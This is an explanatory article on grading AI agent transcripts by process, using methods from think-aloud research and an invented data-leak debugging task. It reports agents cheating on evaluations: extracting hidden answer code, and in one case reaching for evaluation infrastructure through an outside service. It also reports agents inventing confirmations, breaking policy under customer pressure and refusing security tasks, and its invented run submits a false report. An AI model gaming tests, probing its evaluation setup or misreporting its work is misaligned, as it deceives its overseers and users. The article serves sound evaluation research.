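# Scoring AI agent transcripts by process, with methods from the study of human expert problem solving

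## Agents, transcripts and pass/fail scores

Process scoring grades an AI agent on how it worked through a task, using the written record of each attempt. Most agent evaluations instead use a checker that marks the attempt pass or fail based only on the final result. Psychologists had the same problem with people long before AI agents existed, because a correct answer to a puzzle was little evidence of how someone had solved it. So they asked people to talk while they worked, interviewed experts about their decisions, and wrote rules for turning the resulting text into data. Many of these methods look transferable to agents, though some may not be, since a language model is not a person talking.

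### What an agent is and what it leaves behind

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, using tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser, and reading the results until it stops. The *scaffold* is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the prompts, the tools and the control code. It determines, for example, which commands the agent can use and how many steps it gets. Testing an agent means testing the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models) points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, so a poor score can come from either one.

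A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, also called a trial or an epoch. Its *transcript* is the full record of the run: the instructions, the model's text, the tool calls and their results, and events such as a crash or an expired time limit. "Trace", "trajectory" and "log" often mean the same thing, though *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record that the system generates, including timestamps and earlier scores. Many models write out their thinking before they answer or act. That part of the transcript is the *reasoning trace*, and whether an evaluator can see it depends on the model and the setup.

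Transcripts are long. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 transcripts from agents built on nine models and tested on 71 cybersecurity tasks. Many were the length of a novel. More recent runs are much longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a single run in which an agent had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The transcript came to almost 13 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is more than anyone would read in full. The lead agent made about 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the text.

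A much smaller task will serve as the example from here on. It is invented, and so are all its runs and numbers. An agent receives a folder with the code and data of a published machine-learning paper. The paper reports that its model labels 94% of test images correctly, but nobody has reproduced that accuracy on new images, where the model gets only 81% right. The cause, which the agent has to find, is that test data leaked into training: the model learned from many of the same images that the paper's team later tested it on. The work has six *milestones*, checkable intermediate states on the way to completing the task:

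- M1: run the code.
- M2: reproduce the discrepancy, by getting both the 94% and the 81%.
- M3: locate the cause.
- M4: fix it.
- M5: confirm the fix with a controlled rerun, in which nothing else changes.
- M6: submit an accurate report.

A run passes only if it reaches M6. Here are five excerpts from the transcript of an invented run that passed, with most of the steps between them left out.

| Part of the transcript | Invented text |
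|---|---|
| Instruction | The paper in this folder reports 94% accuracy. On the images in `fresh/` its model reaches only 81%. Find the cause, repair the code, confirm the repair and submit a report. |
| Reasoning | I get 94% on the paper's test images and 81% on the fresh ones, so the gap is real. Either the fresh images are harder, or the training set overlaps with the test set. Comparing the files will settle the second quickly. |
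| Tool call | `python compare_files.py data/train data/test` |
| Tool result | `2000 test files checked; 1368 identical files in data/train` |
| Submission | The training folder contained 1,368 of the 2,000 test images. I removed them and retrained with the same settings. Accuracy on the test images fell from 94% to 81%, which matches the fresh images. |

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a record like this into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. The instruction is an input. The reasoning, tool call and tool result are one turn of the loop, which may repeat a few times or thousands of times. The submission is an output, and Kirgis and colleagues want the grader's decision and its grounds stored next to it, because graders make mistakes. Reconstructing what the agent was given can be harder than the table suggests,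 because instructions can come from the task, the scaffold and the company that provides the model.

The reasoning and the tool result are different sorts of evidence. The tool result records what a program printed when it ran. The reasoning is text that the model produced about its own work, and how far that text reflects what really led to the next action is an open matter. (The arithmetic of the example does at least hold together: a model that labels all 1,368 leaked images correctly, and 81% of the other 632, scores 94%.)

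### How an outcome score works

An *outcome score* depends only on the final result and is usually 1 or 0 for a single run. In the invented task, a grader could check the submitted report against an answer key and score the run 1 if the report names the leak as the cause and gives a corrected accuracy within one percentage point of 81%.

Real benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, do much the same. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for a shop and an airline. When a conversation ends, a program compares the final state of the company's database with the one state that counts as correct. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. The program scores each check 1 or 0 and multiplies the scores, so one failed check gives the whole run a 0. The wording of the conversation can vary. Anthropic's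 reason for checking the database is that an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists.

Agents behave differently from run to run, so evaluators repeat the task and report a *pass rate*, the share of runs that passed. For example, Dubois and colleagues ran 40 security tasks ten times each and scored all 400 runs as pass or fail. For a set of tasks, evaluators usually report the average of the pass rates as the main result.

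That average can hide how consistent an agent is, which matters a good deal to users. Suppose one agent always passes the first of two tasks and never the second, while another passes each task half of the time. Both average 50%, but only the first agent's result on a given task is predictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize accuracy figures in general for this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

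The two agents score differently on pass^k (read "pass hat k"), a stricter measure proposed by Yao and colleagues. It is the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. With k set to 3, the predictable agent still scores 50%, while the coin-tossing agent drops to 12.5%. In Anthropic's example, an agent that passes 75% of single attempts has only about a 42% chance of passing three in a row. The more lenient pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

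An evaluator estimates pass^k from a limited number of runs by calculating the share of all k-run combinations in which every run passed. If an agent passed 7 of 10 runs and k is 3, there are 120 ways to pick three runs. All three runs passed in 35 of those combinations, so the estimate is 35/120, or 29%. Cubing the observed 70% pass rate would give 34%, but that method overestimates pass^k on average.

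### Two failures with the same score

Here are two invented runs that failed. In Run A, an old software library will not install. The agent tries the same command with small variations until it runs out of steps. The paper's code never runs, and the agent reaches no milestone.

In Run B the agent runs the code, gets the 94% and the 81%, finds the duplicated images, removes them, retrains with the same settings and sees the accuracy fall to 81%. With these steps it reaches M1 to M5. In the report it then submits, it blames the gap on a changed library version and does not mention the duplicates. The report is wrong, so Run B does not reach M6.

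Both runs score 0. Repeating them does not help, because the scores are not equal by chance. Ten runs like A and ten runs like B each have a pass rate of 0% and a pass^k of 0. An evaluator who had only these numbers would conclude that the two agents were equally unable to do the task, even though one of them had done nearly all of it in all ten runs.

A *process score* depends on how the run went, whatever its final result. The crudest one for this task would count milestones, giving Run A 0 out of 6 and Run B 5 out of 6. That ordering seems right if the score is meant to show whether the agent can debug machine-learning code. But someone who meant to act on the agent's report might well prefer Run A, which failed visibly, to Run B, which gave a plausible but false explanation. A milestone count therefore measures something different from a pass mark, and the evaluator has to know which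 of the two they need.

Passes can be equally uninformative. An agent could pass the invented task with a lucky guess, since leaked test data is a common fault and the instruction already contains the figure of 81%. Kirgis and colleagues have collected real cases in which scores overstated or understated what an agent could do. They also argue that reading transcripts of existing runs takes far fewer resources than making more runs, which matters when a single run can take days.

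### Two methods from the study of people

In a *think-aloud protocol*, a person says their thoughts aloud while solving a problem, and researchers transcribe the speech. They then divide the transcript into pieces and sort them into categories such as "proposes a cause" or "checks a result". The classic defence of the method is *Verbal Reports as Data*, by the psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980). They proposed that such reports are data, but that anyone who uses them must explain the mechanism that produces them. Their explanation was that people told to think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory. A reasoning trace looks a lot like a think-aloud protocol, but a different mechanism produces it, so anyone who uses it as data needs a separate explanation.

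*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the decisions, cues and knowledge behind skilled work. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning experts use it without normally stating it, so they may leave out what makes them good when asked in general terms how they work. Interviewers can keep the expert on a particular recent case instead, as they did in *Gastroscopy for dyspepsia*, a study of how doctors think about referring patients for a stomach examination. Interviews are the most common method. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, found 73 studies that used interviews, 27 that used observation and 10 that used think-aloud exercises. For the invented task, an interviewer might ask a researcher who has caught a data leak what first made them suspicious. The answer would help decide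 what to credit in an agent's transcript.

### Consistent scores and justified claims

Any score based on someone's reading of a transcript raises concerns about reliability and validity, which are easy to confuse. *Reliability* is how consistent the score would be if the same thing were measured again. *Validity* is how well the score supports the claim that someone makes from it.

Suppose three adults each measure a child in shoes, and all three get 122 cm. The measurement is reliable because the results agree. It is not valid evidence of how much the child has grown since last year, when they were measured barefoot, because the shoes add height. It may still be valid for a fairground ride that admits children by their height in shoes. Validity depends on the claim and the use, so calling a test "valid" is incomplete without saying what the test is meant to show. If the child had been jumping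 about and the adults had got 117, 125 and 121 cm, the measurement would have been unreliable and a poor basis for either purpose.

Transcripts work the same way. Two people who read Run B separately may both record that the agent located the cause of the discrepancy. *Inter-rater reliability* measures how much they agree, after allowing for matches expected by chance. Their agreement does not show whether the agent can find leaks in other code or just happened to compare the right two folders. The problem is worse when the readers are *judge models*, language models that apply the scoring rules to a transcript, because several of them may share a blind spot and agree on the same wrong label. Pilditch and colleagues accept agreement between judges as a sign of reliability but not of validity. In their view, validity requires comparison with a ground truth, usually the validated judgement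 of a human expert.

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" to mean whether an agent behaves consistently from run to run, withstands disturbances and fails in predictable ways. Here the word always refers to scores. An erratic agent can receive highly reliable scores if everyone who reads its transcripts agrees on how erratic it was.

### When is the process worth reading?

The two failed runs are a good reason to read transcripts, but they are invented, and whoever invents a run knows what happened in it. An evaluator with a real transcript has to work that out, and must choose what size of segment to label, which categories to use and which judge model to trust. Pilditch and colleagues warn that such choices can each be defensible and still combine to produce findings that nobody else can reproduce. A judge model also produces more text that someone has to check. Pass/fail scores are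 crude, but two evaluators with the same answer key will rarely disagree about them. A careless process score could lose that agreement and add only spurious detail.

The question is when reading the process adds trustworthy evidence about capability beyond the outcome score. Run B failed, so the question there is whether an evaluator would be justified in writing, based on that run, that the agent can find and repair a data leak.

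## Deciding what a transcript score has to show

The transcript of Run B is evidence about whether the agent can find and repair a data leak, whether a research group would get useful work out of the agent, and whether anyone could safely act on its reports. The evaluator has to choose which of these claims to test before deciding what to code, and more detail in the transcript would not remove the need to choose. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs are not necessarily sufficient evidence, and that each claim needs evidence, reference criteria and validation that suit it.

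### Three steps from a score to a decision

People who use a benchmark score to decide whether to deploy an agent make several inferences. Kirgis and colleagues separate three, each of which can fail even if the others hold: from score to capability, from capability to real-world use, and from capability to safe use. They identified these by reading hundreds of transcripts from public benchmarks, sorting what had gone wrong, and comparing the results with reports from several evaluation organizations.

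A score does not establish an agent's capability if the agent earned it in a way that the task's designers did not intend. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, faced this problem when it estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half of the time. In some runs the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those runs as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded them. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust, but an evaluator who looked only at outcomes would have had only the largest one.

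Scores can also be too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers, where the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. The grader in the invented task, which requires an accuracy within one percentage point of 81%, could easily do the same.

A real capability may still be of limited use. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects, and automated tests decide whether an agent's patch passes. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 agent patches without knowing whether a person or an agent had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers'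 own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had merged. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others were just badly written by the project's standards. METR does not conclude that agents can't produce mergeable work, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

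The evidence for the link to safe use comes from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) ran three models on it and used a judge model to look for violations in the transcripts, such as a forbidden action or an invented confirmation number. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the domain. In the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% to 61%), but lower when only successes without a violation counted (16% to 27%). Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. Not all of these are serious safety problems, because an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) had already found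 a similar pattern in older web agents, which broke at least one policy in about 38% of the tasks they completed.

The wording of the evaluator's claim partly determines which link a problem weakens. Suppose the invented agent has a limit of 50 steps and runs out. The limit makes the score a poor measure of the agent's general debugging ability. The score is accurate if the claim is only about this agent with 50 steps, but a real user might not impose the same limit.

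### Which coding mistakes matter most

A coder can apply a code where it does not belong (a *false positive*) or miss a case where it does (a *false negative*). Kirgis and colleagues argue that the claim an evaluator chooses to make determines the burden of proof, and therefore which mistake the evaluator should work hardest to avoid.

They use the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that this happens in 5 of 1,000 runs. One judge model flags 40 runs, including all 5. That is a fine result for a safety claim, because someone can read the 40 transcripts, throw out 35 and be left with five real incidents, which may be enough to stop a deployment. A second judge model flags only 3 runs, all correctly. That is worse for a safety claim, because nobody will look at the other two deletions. But for a claim about how often the agent deletes databases,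 the second judge's raw count is much closer to the true rate of 0.5%. It gives 0.3%, while the first judge's gives 4%.

Claims about real-world use often rest on frequencies, such as how common a useful habit is in successful runs. Kirgis and colleagues ask for a calibrated classifier for these claims. A claim that the habit *causes* success requires low rates of both false positives and false negatives, since either can bias the estimate.

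How a coding error affects the inference from score to capability depends on whether it raises or lowers the score. A wrongly awarded milestone makes the agent look more capable than it is. So does a wrongly excused failure, where a coder blames the environment for the agent's own mistake. A missed milestone makes the agent look less capable, so it is the main concern if someone means to cite the result as evidence that an agent *cannot* do something dangerous.

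Here is how this works out for the invented task:

| Claim | Evidence to look for in the transcripts | Most harmful coding mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can find and repair a data leak | A comparison of training and test files, then a repair that removes the overlap | Crediting a lucky guess as a diagnosis |
| A research group would save time by using it | Readable edits, few wasted reruns, a report that a colleague could follow | Mistakes that lean one way and distort how common these are |
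| The group can act on its reports without checking them | False statements in reports, deleted data, altered test files | Missing a false report |

A single run like Run B is enough to sink the claim about unchecked reports.

### What reading the runs did to τ-bench

Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which the agent has to follow a policy document while handling a simulated customer's requests for bookings, changes and refunds. They used runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The score was pass^5, which requires all five attempts at a task to succeed.

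The researchers started with tasks that looked suspicious because nearly every agent failed them or because the more capable agents did relatively badly. Two judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read failed runs alongside the policy and the answer key, and labelled whether the benchmark had caused the failure. The researchers then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine tasks the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions, such as a customer who wants to cancel a reservation but doesn't say which one. Another eight had database or grading errors, including correct cancellations that the grader rejected because the data types didn't match.

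Without those tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They made up half the benchmark, so their own average must have been about 1.6%, which means agents almost never managed five passes on a faulty task.

The agents might not have scored 40% on 50 sound tasks, since nobody knows how they would have done on the faulty ones after a repair. The judge models were also limited to failed runs, so they would miss faults that let agents pass undeservedly. Cao and colleagues found such faults in τ-bench, where the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation while confirming an action, which stopped the agent from carrying it out and produced an accidental success. The corrected average may therefore be slightly too high. The list of faulty tasks does look roughly reproducible. Kirgis and colleagues compared theirs with one made by a team at Amazon, and 20 of the 24 tasks on the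 Amazon list were also on theirs.

They also asked whether the score predicts how an agent would cope when real customers argue. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. A judge model looked for runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy roughly four times as often. Pass^5 can hide this difference because an agent falls short of five passes whether it gives in once in five attempts or every time.

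The factor of four is based on only thirteen tasks, with language models as the customers, so it may not carry over to a real call centre. It seems safer to conclude that agents with similar scores can differ a lot in how easily customers persuade them.

### From a purpose to observable signals

Dubois and colleagues divide log analysis into seven steps. The last three cover building an automated scanner, validating it and using its results. The first four, which an evaluator would need even without a scanner, turn a vague purpose into a question that transcripts can be used to answer.

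The evaluator first decides whether the analysis will answer a primary question, such as whether the agent can do the task, or a secondary one, such as whether the evaluation worked as intended. For the invented task, the purpose is to learn whether the agent can find and repair a data leak, which is a primary question. The evaluator also writes down the context: the scoring rule, the model's settings, the tools, the limits and the instructions. The instructions for this task include the fact that accuracy drops to 81% on fresh images, so no run can show that the agent would have noticed the problem by itself.

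The evaluator next builds a database of runs that can be searched by outcome, length, model and so on. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs from theirs, but they say such decisions depend on the goal of the analysis. If 4 out of 60 runs of the invented task ended early because the computer crashed, it would be reasonable to drop them. It would not be reasonable to drop the runs that hit the step limit, because that would remove many of the agent's failures. The evaluator can also attach material that readers will need later, such as the list of the 1,368 duplicated images.

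Then someone has to read transcripts by hand, a step that Dubois and colleagues say people are often tempted to skip. They suggest sampling across lengths and scores, and picking out odd cases: runs that came close to a limit, runs with tool errors, and successes with suspiciously few steps. An agent that passes the invented task in six steps may have guessed. Reading only the start and end of some transcripts can also help, because it leaves time to cover more of them. This reading produces hunches, which need systematic analysis before they count as findings.

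In Dubois and colleagues' worked example, agents had scored unexpectedly low on security tasks. When they read some of the failed transcripts, they found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. They then searched all the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught a few refusals but missed others, because models word their refusals in many ways.

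That refined the question from "Why did the agent fail?" to "Are task failures due to refusal behaviours?" The signals to look for were explicit refusals and indirect ones, in which the agent drifts off to something else. Signals can belong to a single message, a whole transcript or a set of transcripts. Dubois and colleagues also advise dealing with problems in the environment first, since these can confound any measurement of capability. Run A, for example, shows nothing about debugging if no version of the old library can be installed on that computer.

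For the invented task, a refined question might ask in what share of the failed runs the agent found the leak before it submitted its report. The signals would be a tool call that compares the contents of the training and test folders, a result that shows the overlap, and a later step that acts on it. The word "leak" would be a poor signal, because an agent can list leaks among ten possible causes and never check for one, and because none of the five excerpts from the passing run contains the word.

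Run B shows all three signals, so the evaluator can write that the agent located and repaired the leak in that run. To write that the agent can locate and repair leaks in general, the evaluator needs more runs and some reason to think the agent's method would work on other leaks.

### Is it worth scoring the process at all?

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to log analysis, and all three apply to process scoring.

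Many of the failures above are failures of benchmarks, so perhaps evaluators should just build better ones. There is a good case for this. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, has since corrected its airline, retail and telecom tasks, largely thanks to outside audits. Princeton's leaderboard page, *Benchmark*, now takes its main results from a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks. OpenAI has also found faults in coding benchmarks, and reports that such faults have recently become easier to detect. Successful cheating may also be uncommon. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past transcripts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on the security benchmark Cybench and at least 4.8% of runs on an internal benchmark.

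But designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially in long tasks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation infrastructure. A designer would probably not have thought to check for that. Kirgis and colleagues also found the faults in τ-bench by reading failed runs, so fixing the benchmark was not really an alternative to reading transcripts.

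This reply shows that evaluators should read transcripts before trusting a new benchmark, and probably again when a stronger agent takes it, but not that they should *score* the process. After reading the transcripts, they can repair the task and report an ordinary pass rate. AISI uses transcripts in much this way, reviewing them by hand to check that cheating has not inflated its published results.

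A benchmark is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test predicts little. An agent that passed the invented task by finding the answer key in the folder would be no help with the next paper. Another objection is that only outcomes matter in the real world, so success by an unforeseen shortcut is a sign of capability and evaluators should not dictate the route. Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses evaluation with deployment. Taken literally, the objection would also require METR to report a time horizon of more than 270 hours, which METR puts well outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

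That seems right, but some of the evidence for reading the process is evidence for better outcome measures. METR's maintainers read patches, not transcripts. A customer who receives an invented confirmation number has had a bad outcome, which τ-bench's database check does not record. Run B's false report is also an outcome, and the pass mark detected it. But an outcome score cannot give Run B credit for the five milestones it reached, or show that an agent tried something harmful and failed. Kirgis and colleagues do not measure whether process scores predict performance on new tasks better than pass rates do. So an evaluator who can directly measure the outcome they care about, under realistic conditions and often enough, may not need much else, though few evaluators can do this for long and expensive tasks.

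The most worrying objection for practitioners is that scoring long transcripts takes judge models and complicated rubrics, which themselves need evaluating. The τ-bench study itself supports this objection. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks as faulty, but the researchers considered 12 of those sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 9 they considered sound.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader. The difference in difficulty appears to depend on the question. When Dubois and colleagues had a judge model sort transcripts into four categories of refusal, it matched the researcher's labels 99% of the time. Deciding whether a benchmark or an agent is at fault means working out what the policy required, which is a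 large part of the task itself. Between a quarter and a third of the flags on that question were wrong.

In practice, the regress stops when people label some of the transcripts themselves and compare their labels with the judge model's. The reply therefore shows that judge models are good for finding things that people can then check, but it does not justify publishing a judge model's raw counts as results. Kirgis and colleagues could check all 50 tasks by hand, but nobody can do that for the longest transcripts, so the evaluator has to decide how much unchecked judging is acceptable for the claim being made.

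## How psychologists turn think-aloud recordings into data

After choosing a claim, an evaluator still has to turn a long transcript into codes that someone else can check. Psychologists do the same with recordings of people thinking aloud. They rely on a theory about which thoughts people say aloud and a procedure for dividing up and coding the recorded speech. The procedure suits agent transcripts much better than the theory does.

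### What people can put into words

Ericsson and Simon treat speech as a measurement, like reaction times or eye movements, and do not assume that people describe their own thinking correctly. They point out that researchers ask participants to state the solution to a problem, not just raise a hand when they have solved it, because it is hard to see how someone could state the solution without having found it. Likewise, a person who describes a specific subgoal that suits the problem and fits their other behaviour probably used it.

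Their theory relies on two kinds of memory. *Short-term memory* holds what a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at a time, and *long-term memory* holds almost everything else the person knows. People can only report what is in short-term memory, so they first have to retrieve anything older from long-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head produces several intermediate results, such as 315 (7 times 45), and can say them aloud. But a person adding 3 and 4 just remembers the answer, 7, and has no steps to report.

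Some thinking therefore never shows up in speech. People can recognize a familiar thing in a tenth of a second or less, and the stages of recognition do not pass through short-term memory. As a skill becomes automatic with practice, its intermediate steps also drop out of short-term memory, so experts are least able to report the steps they have practised most. A researcher who has caught many data leaks might glance at the folders in the invented task and say only "duplicates". A coder could not conclude from the missing steps that the researcher had guessed.

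Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization by what a person has to do to a thought before saying it:

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says a thought that is already in words | Saying the digits of a sum while working it out |
| 2 | Puts a thought of another kind into words | Describing an imagined chess position |
| 3 | Selects certain thoughts, or works out something extra | Reporting only the traffic hazards while driving, or giving a reason for a move |

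The theory predicts that speaking at Levels 1 and 2 doesn't change the course of a person's thinking, though Level 2 may slow it a little. Level 3 can change the course, because it makes people attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

Researchers ask people to think aloud but not to explain themselves. A question such as "Why did you try that?" might make a person invent a reason on the spot, or hint at what the experimenter thinks is important. In *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, Waterman and Newell (1971) print the instructions for one think-aloud session. The person was to say whatever was on their mind, "however fragmentary, trivial, apparently irrelevant, impolitic, or indiscreet". If they fell silent, the experimenter said only "please talk". Psychologists still dispute whether even plain thinking aloud changes thought. In *How to Study Thinking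 in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) reply to Smagorinsky, who holds that thinking becomes more articulate as people put it into speech.

People give a *concurrent* report while they work and a *retrospective* report afterwards. If the task was short and the researcher asks immediately, some of the relevant information is still in short-term memory. Otherwise people have to retrieve it from long-term memory, but much of it was never stored there, because storing a new item takes about 8 to 10 seconds. They may also mix up similar problems. General questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" produce the least useful reports, because people can answer with how they think the tasks should be done.

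The wording of a question also affects how strong the answer is as evidence. If a researcher wants to know whether someone used a particular subgoal, a "yes" to "Did you use this subgoal?" is weak evidence, since the person could say it without remembering anything. Naming the subgoal in reply to "Which subgoals did you use?" is stronger evidence, although that question still reveals that the researcher expects subgoals. Mentioning the subgoal unprompted is stronger still. By this standard, an evaluator who asked the invented agent after its run whether it had checked for duplicates would get the weakest kind of evidence, even if the agent were a person.

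### From a recording to codes

The work starts before anyone listens to a recording. Researchers first analyse the task, to find out what a solver could know at each point and which moves are available. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who developed the method, often used this puzzle:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
--------
  ROBERT
```

Each letter stands for a different digit, and D is 5. The solver has to find the digits for the other nine letters. Newell and Simon, in *Human Problem Solving*, count 362,880 possible assignments and estimate that someone who tried five a minute would need a month. Many people finish within ten minutes, so they can't be trying the assignments one by one.

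The task analysis shows that a solver can always work on the column they know most about. The right-hand column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O again, which is only possible if E is 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E is 9, and that column also carries 1. In the leftmost column R is therefore 6 + G, which makes it 7 or 8. The second column from the right adds two equal numbers and a carried 1, so R is odd and must be 7. A = 4, L = 8 and G = 1 follow in much the same way, leaving only 2, 3 and 6 for O, B and N.

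This gives a predicted path to compare with the recordings, and people do find the digits in roughly this order. But Simon and Newell warn that such a match reveals more about the puzzle than about the person, because anyone who adapts well to a task will do what the task requires. Solvers reveal their own limits mainly when the task strains them.

The researchers then transcribe the recording. Waterman and Newell also note when the person writes something down, so they can match the speech to the written work.

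The next step is segmentation. Waterman and Newell divide the transcript into *topic segments*, each about a single topic. They use three kinds of clue to find the boundaries. A segment should mention at most one unknown and one value, it should have one verb and stay within a sentence, and it often ends with a pause or a falling voice. They estimate that these rules alone would divide about 75% of one person's transcript correctly.

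A coder then assigns each segment to a category from the task analysis, such as "knows that a letter is odd" or "works on a column". Ericsson and Simon's later book *Protocol Analysis* recommends giving coders little context, because a coder who knows that the person went on to solve the puzzle may read the solution into an earlier, vaguer remark. But too little context makes coding impossible. If someone says that "this" will be 7, the coder has to know which letters still had no digit. A reasonable compromise is to show coders what came before a segment and hide what came after.

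### The problem behaviour graph

To show the whole path, including its dead ends, Newell and Simon described a person's *problem space*, which consists of all the states of knowledge the person could be in and the *operators*, or moves, that lead from one state to another. The volunteer in Waterman and Newell's example, Subject 3, could have seven kinds of knowledge about the puzzle, such as that a letter equals some digit or is even. The four operators were processing a column, assigning a value, listing the possible values, and testing whether a digit is allowed.

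Here are a few lines from the start of Subject 3's session, with columns numbered from the right.

| Line | What Subject 3 said | Operator | Resulting knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | "each D is 5" | None: the instructions gave this | D = 5 |
| 7 | "therefore, T is zero" | Process column 1 | T = 0, and 1 carries into column 2 |
| 21 | "I'm carrying a 1" | None | Nothing new |
| 22 | "R has to be an odd number" | Process column 2 | R is odd |
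| 23–25 | That two numbers add up to an even number, and that 1 is odd | Process column 2 again | R is odd |

In a *problem behaviour graph*, each state of knowledge is a node and each use of an operator is a link:

```
[D = 5] --column 1--> [T = 0, carry 1] --column 2--> [R is odd]
                              |
                      [T = 0, carry 1] --column 2--> [R is odd]
```

Time runs from left to right and then down. Every visit to a state gets its own node, so the lower row shows that Subject 3 went back and processed column 2 a second time.

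Returns matter more when a solver has made a wrong assumption. Waterman and Newell give an invented example in which a solver assumes that L is 3 and works out that R is 7, but then gets R = 9 from another column. The solver has to drop the assumption and everything that followed from it. The graph shows this as a new branch, which starts before the assumption and has the solver trying L = 2 instead. A list of steps would contain the same events, but readers would have to work out which conclusions still held.

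The graph still depends on the coder's interpretation. It shows Subject 3 knowing about the carried 1 from line 7 onward, though the subject first mentions it at line 21. The remark about even numbers is false as stated, since 2 and 3 make 5, and makes sense only if the coder takes it to be about the two Ls. A coder who valued efficiency might call the second visit to column 2 wasted because it added no knowledge, while another might consider it a useful check.

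### Why the graphs went out of use

*The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) describes Newell and Simon's full method. They identified a person's problem space, turned the recording into a path through it, and looked for rules that explained each choice of operator. They then wrote the rules into a computer program and checked whether it took the same path. They judged the rules partly by the share of the person's steps that the rules covered.

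This was a demanding standard, and according to Ohlsson nobody draws problem behaviour graphs any more. One reason is that the method had no systematic way to combine results from different people. Newell and Simon's search for general strategies also failed. Someone evaluating agents would soon have trouble combining results too, because 400 runs would produce 400 graphs and no obvious way to summarize them.

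The psychologist Micheline Chi (1997) set out a procedure better suited to summaries in *Quantifying Qualitative Analyses of Verbal Data*. It has eight steps:

1. Reduce the transcripts, or take a sample of them.
2. Divide what remains into segments.
3. Choose or develop a coding scheme.
4. Decide what counts as evidence for each code.
5. Depict the coded data, for example in a table or a graph.
6. Look for patterns.
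7. Interpret the patterns.
8. Repeat the process if necessary, perhaps with larger or smaller segments.

Newell and Simon mostly wanted to test a model of how someone solves a problem. Chi mainly studies what people know, and she also uses explanations and interviews as data.

An evaluator might apply her steps to the invented task as follows, again with invented numbers. The evaluator takes 40 runs, keeps only the part between the reproduced discrepancy (M2) and the report, and treats each turn as a segment. The codes are "names a possible cause", "tests a cause" and "acts on the result", and a turn counts as a test only if it includes a tool call whose result could have ruled the cause out. A table of the counts shows that passing runs name three causes on average and test two, while failing runs name six and test one. The evaluator might interpret this as a lack of testing in the failing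 runs, but those runs may also have ended before the agent could test more, so a second round of coding might record how many steps were left. If the evaluator adjusted the codes until a pattern appeared, they should also check the pattern on runs they have not yet read.

### What coding revealed about experts

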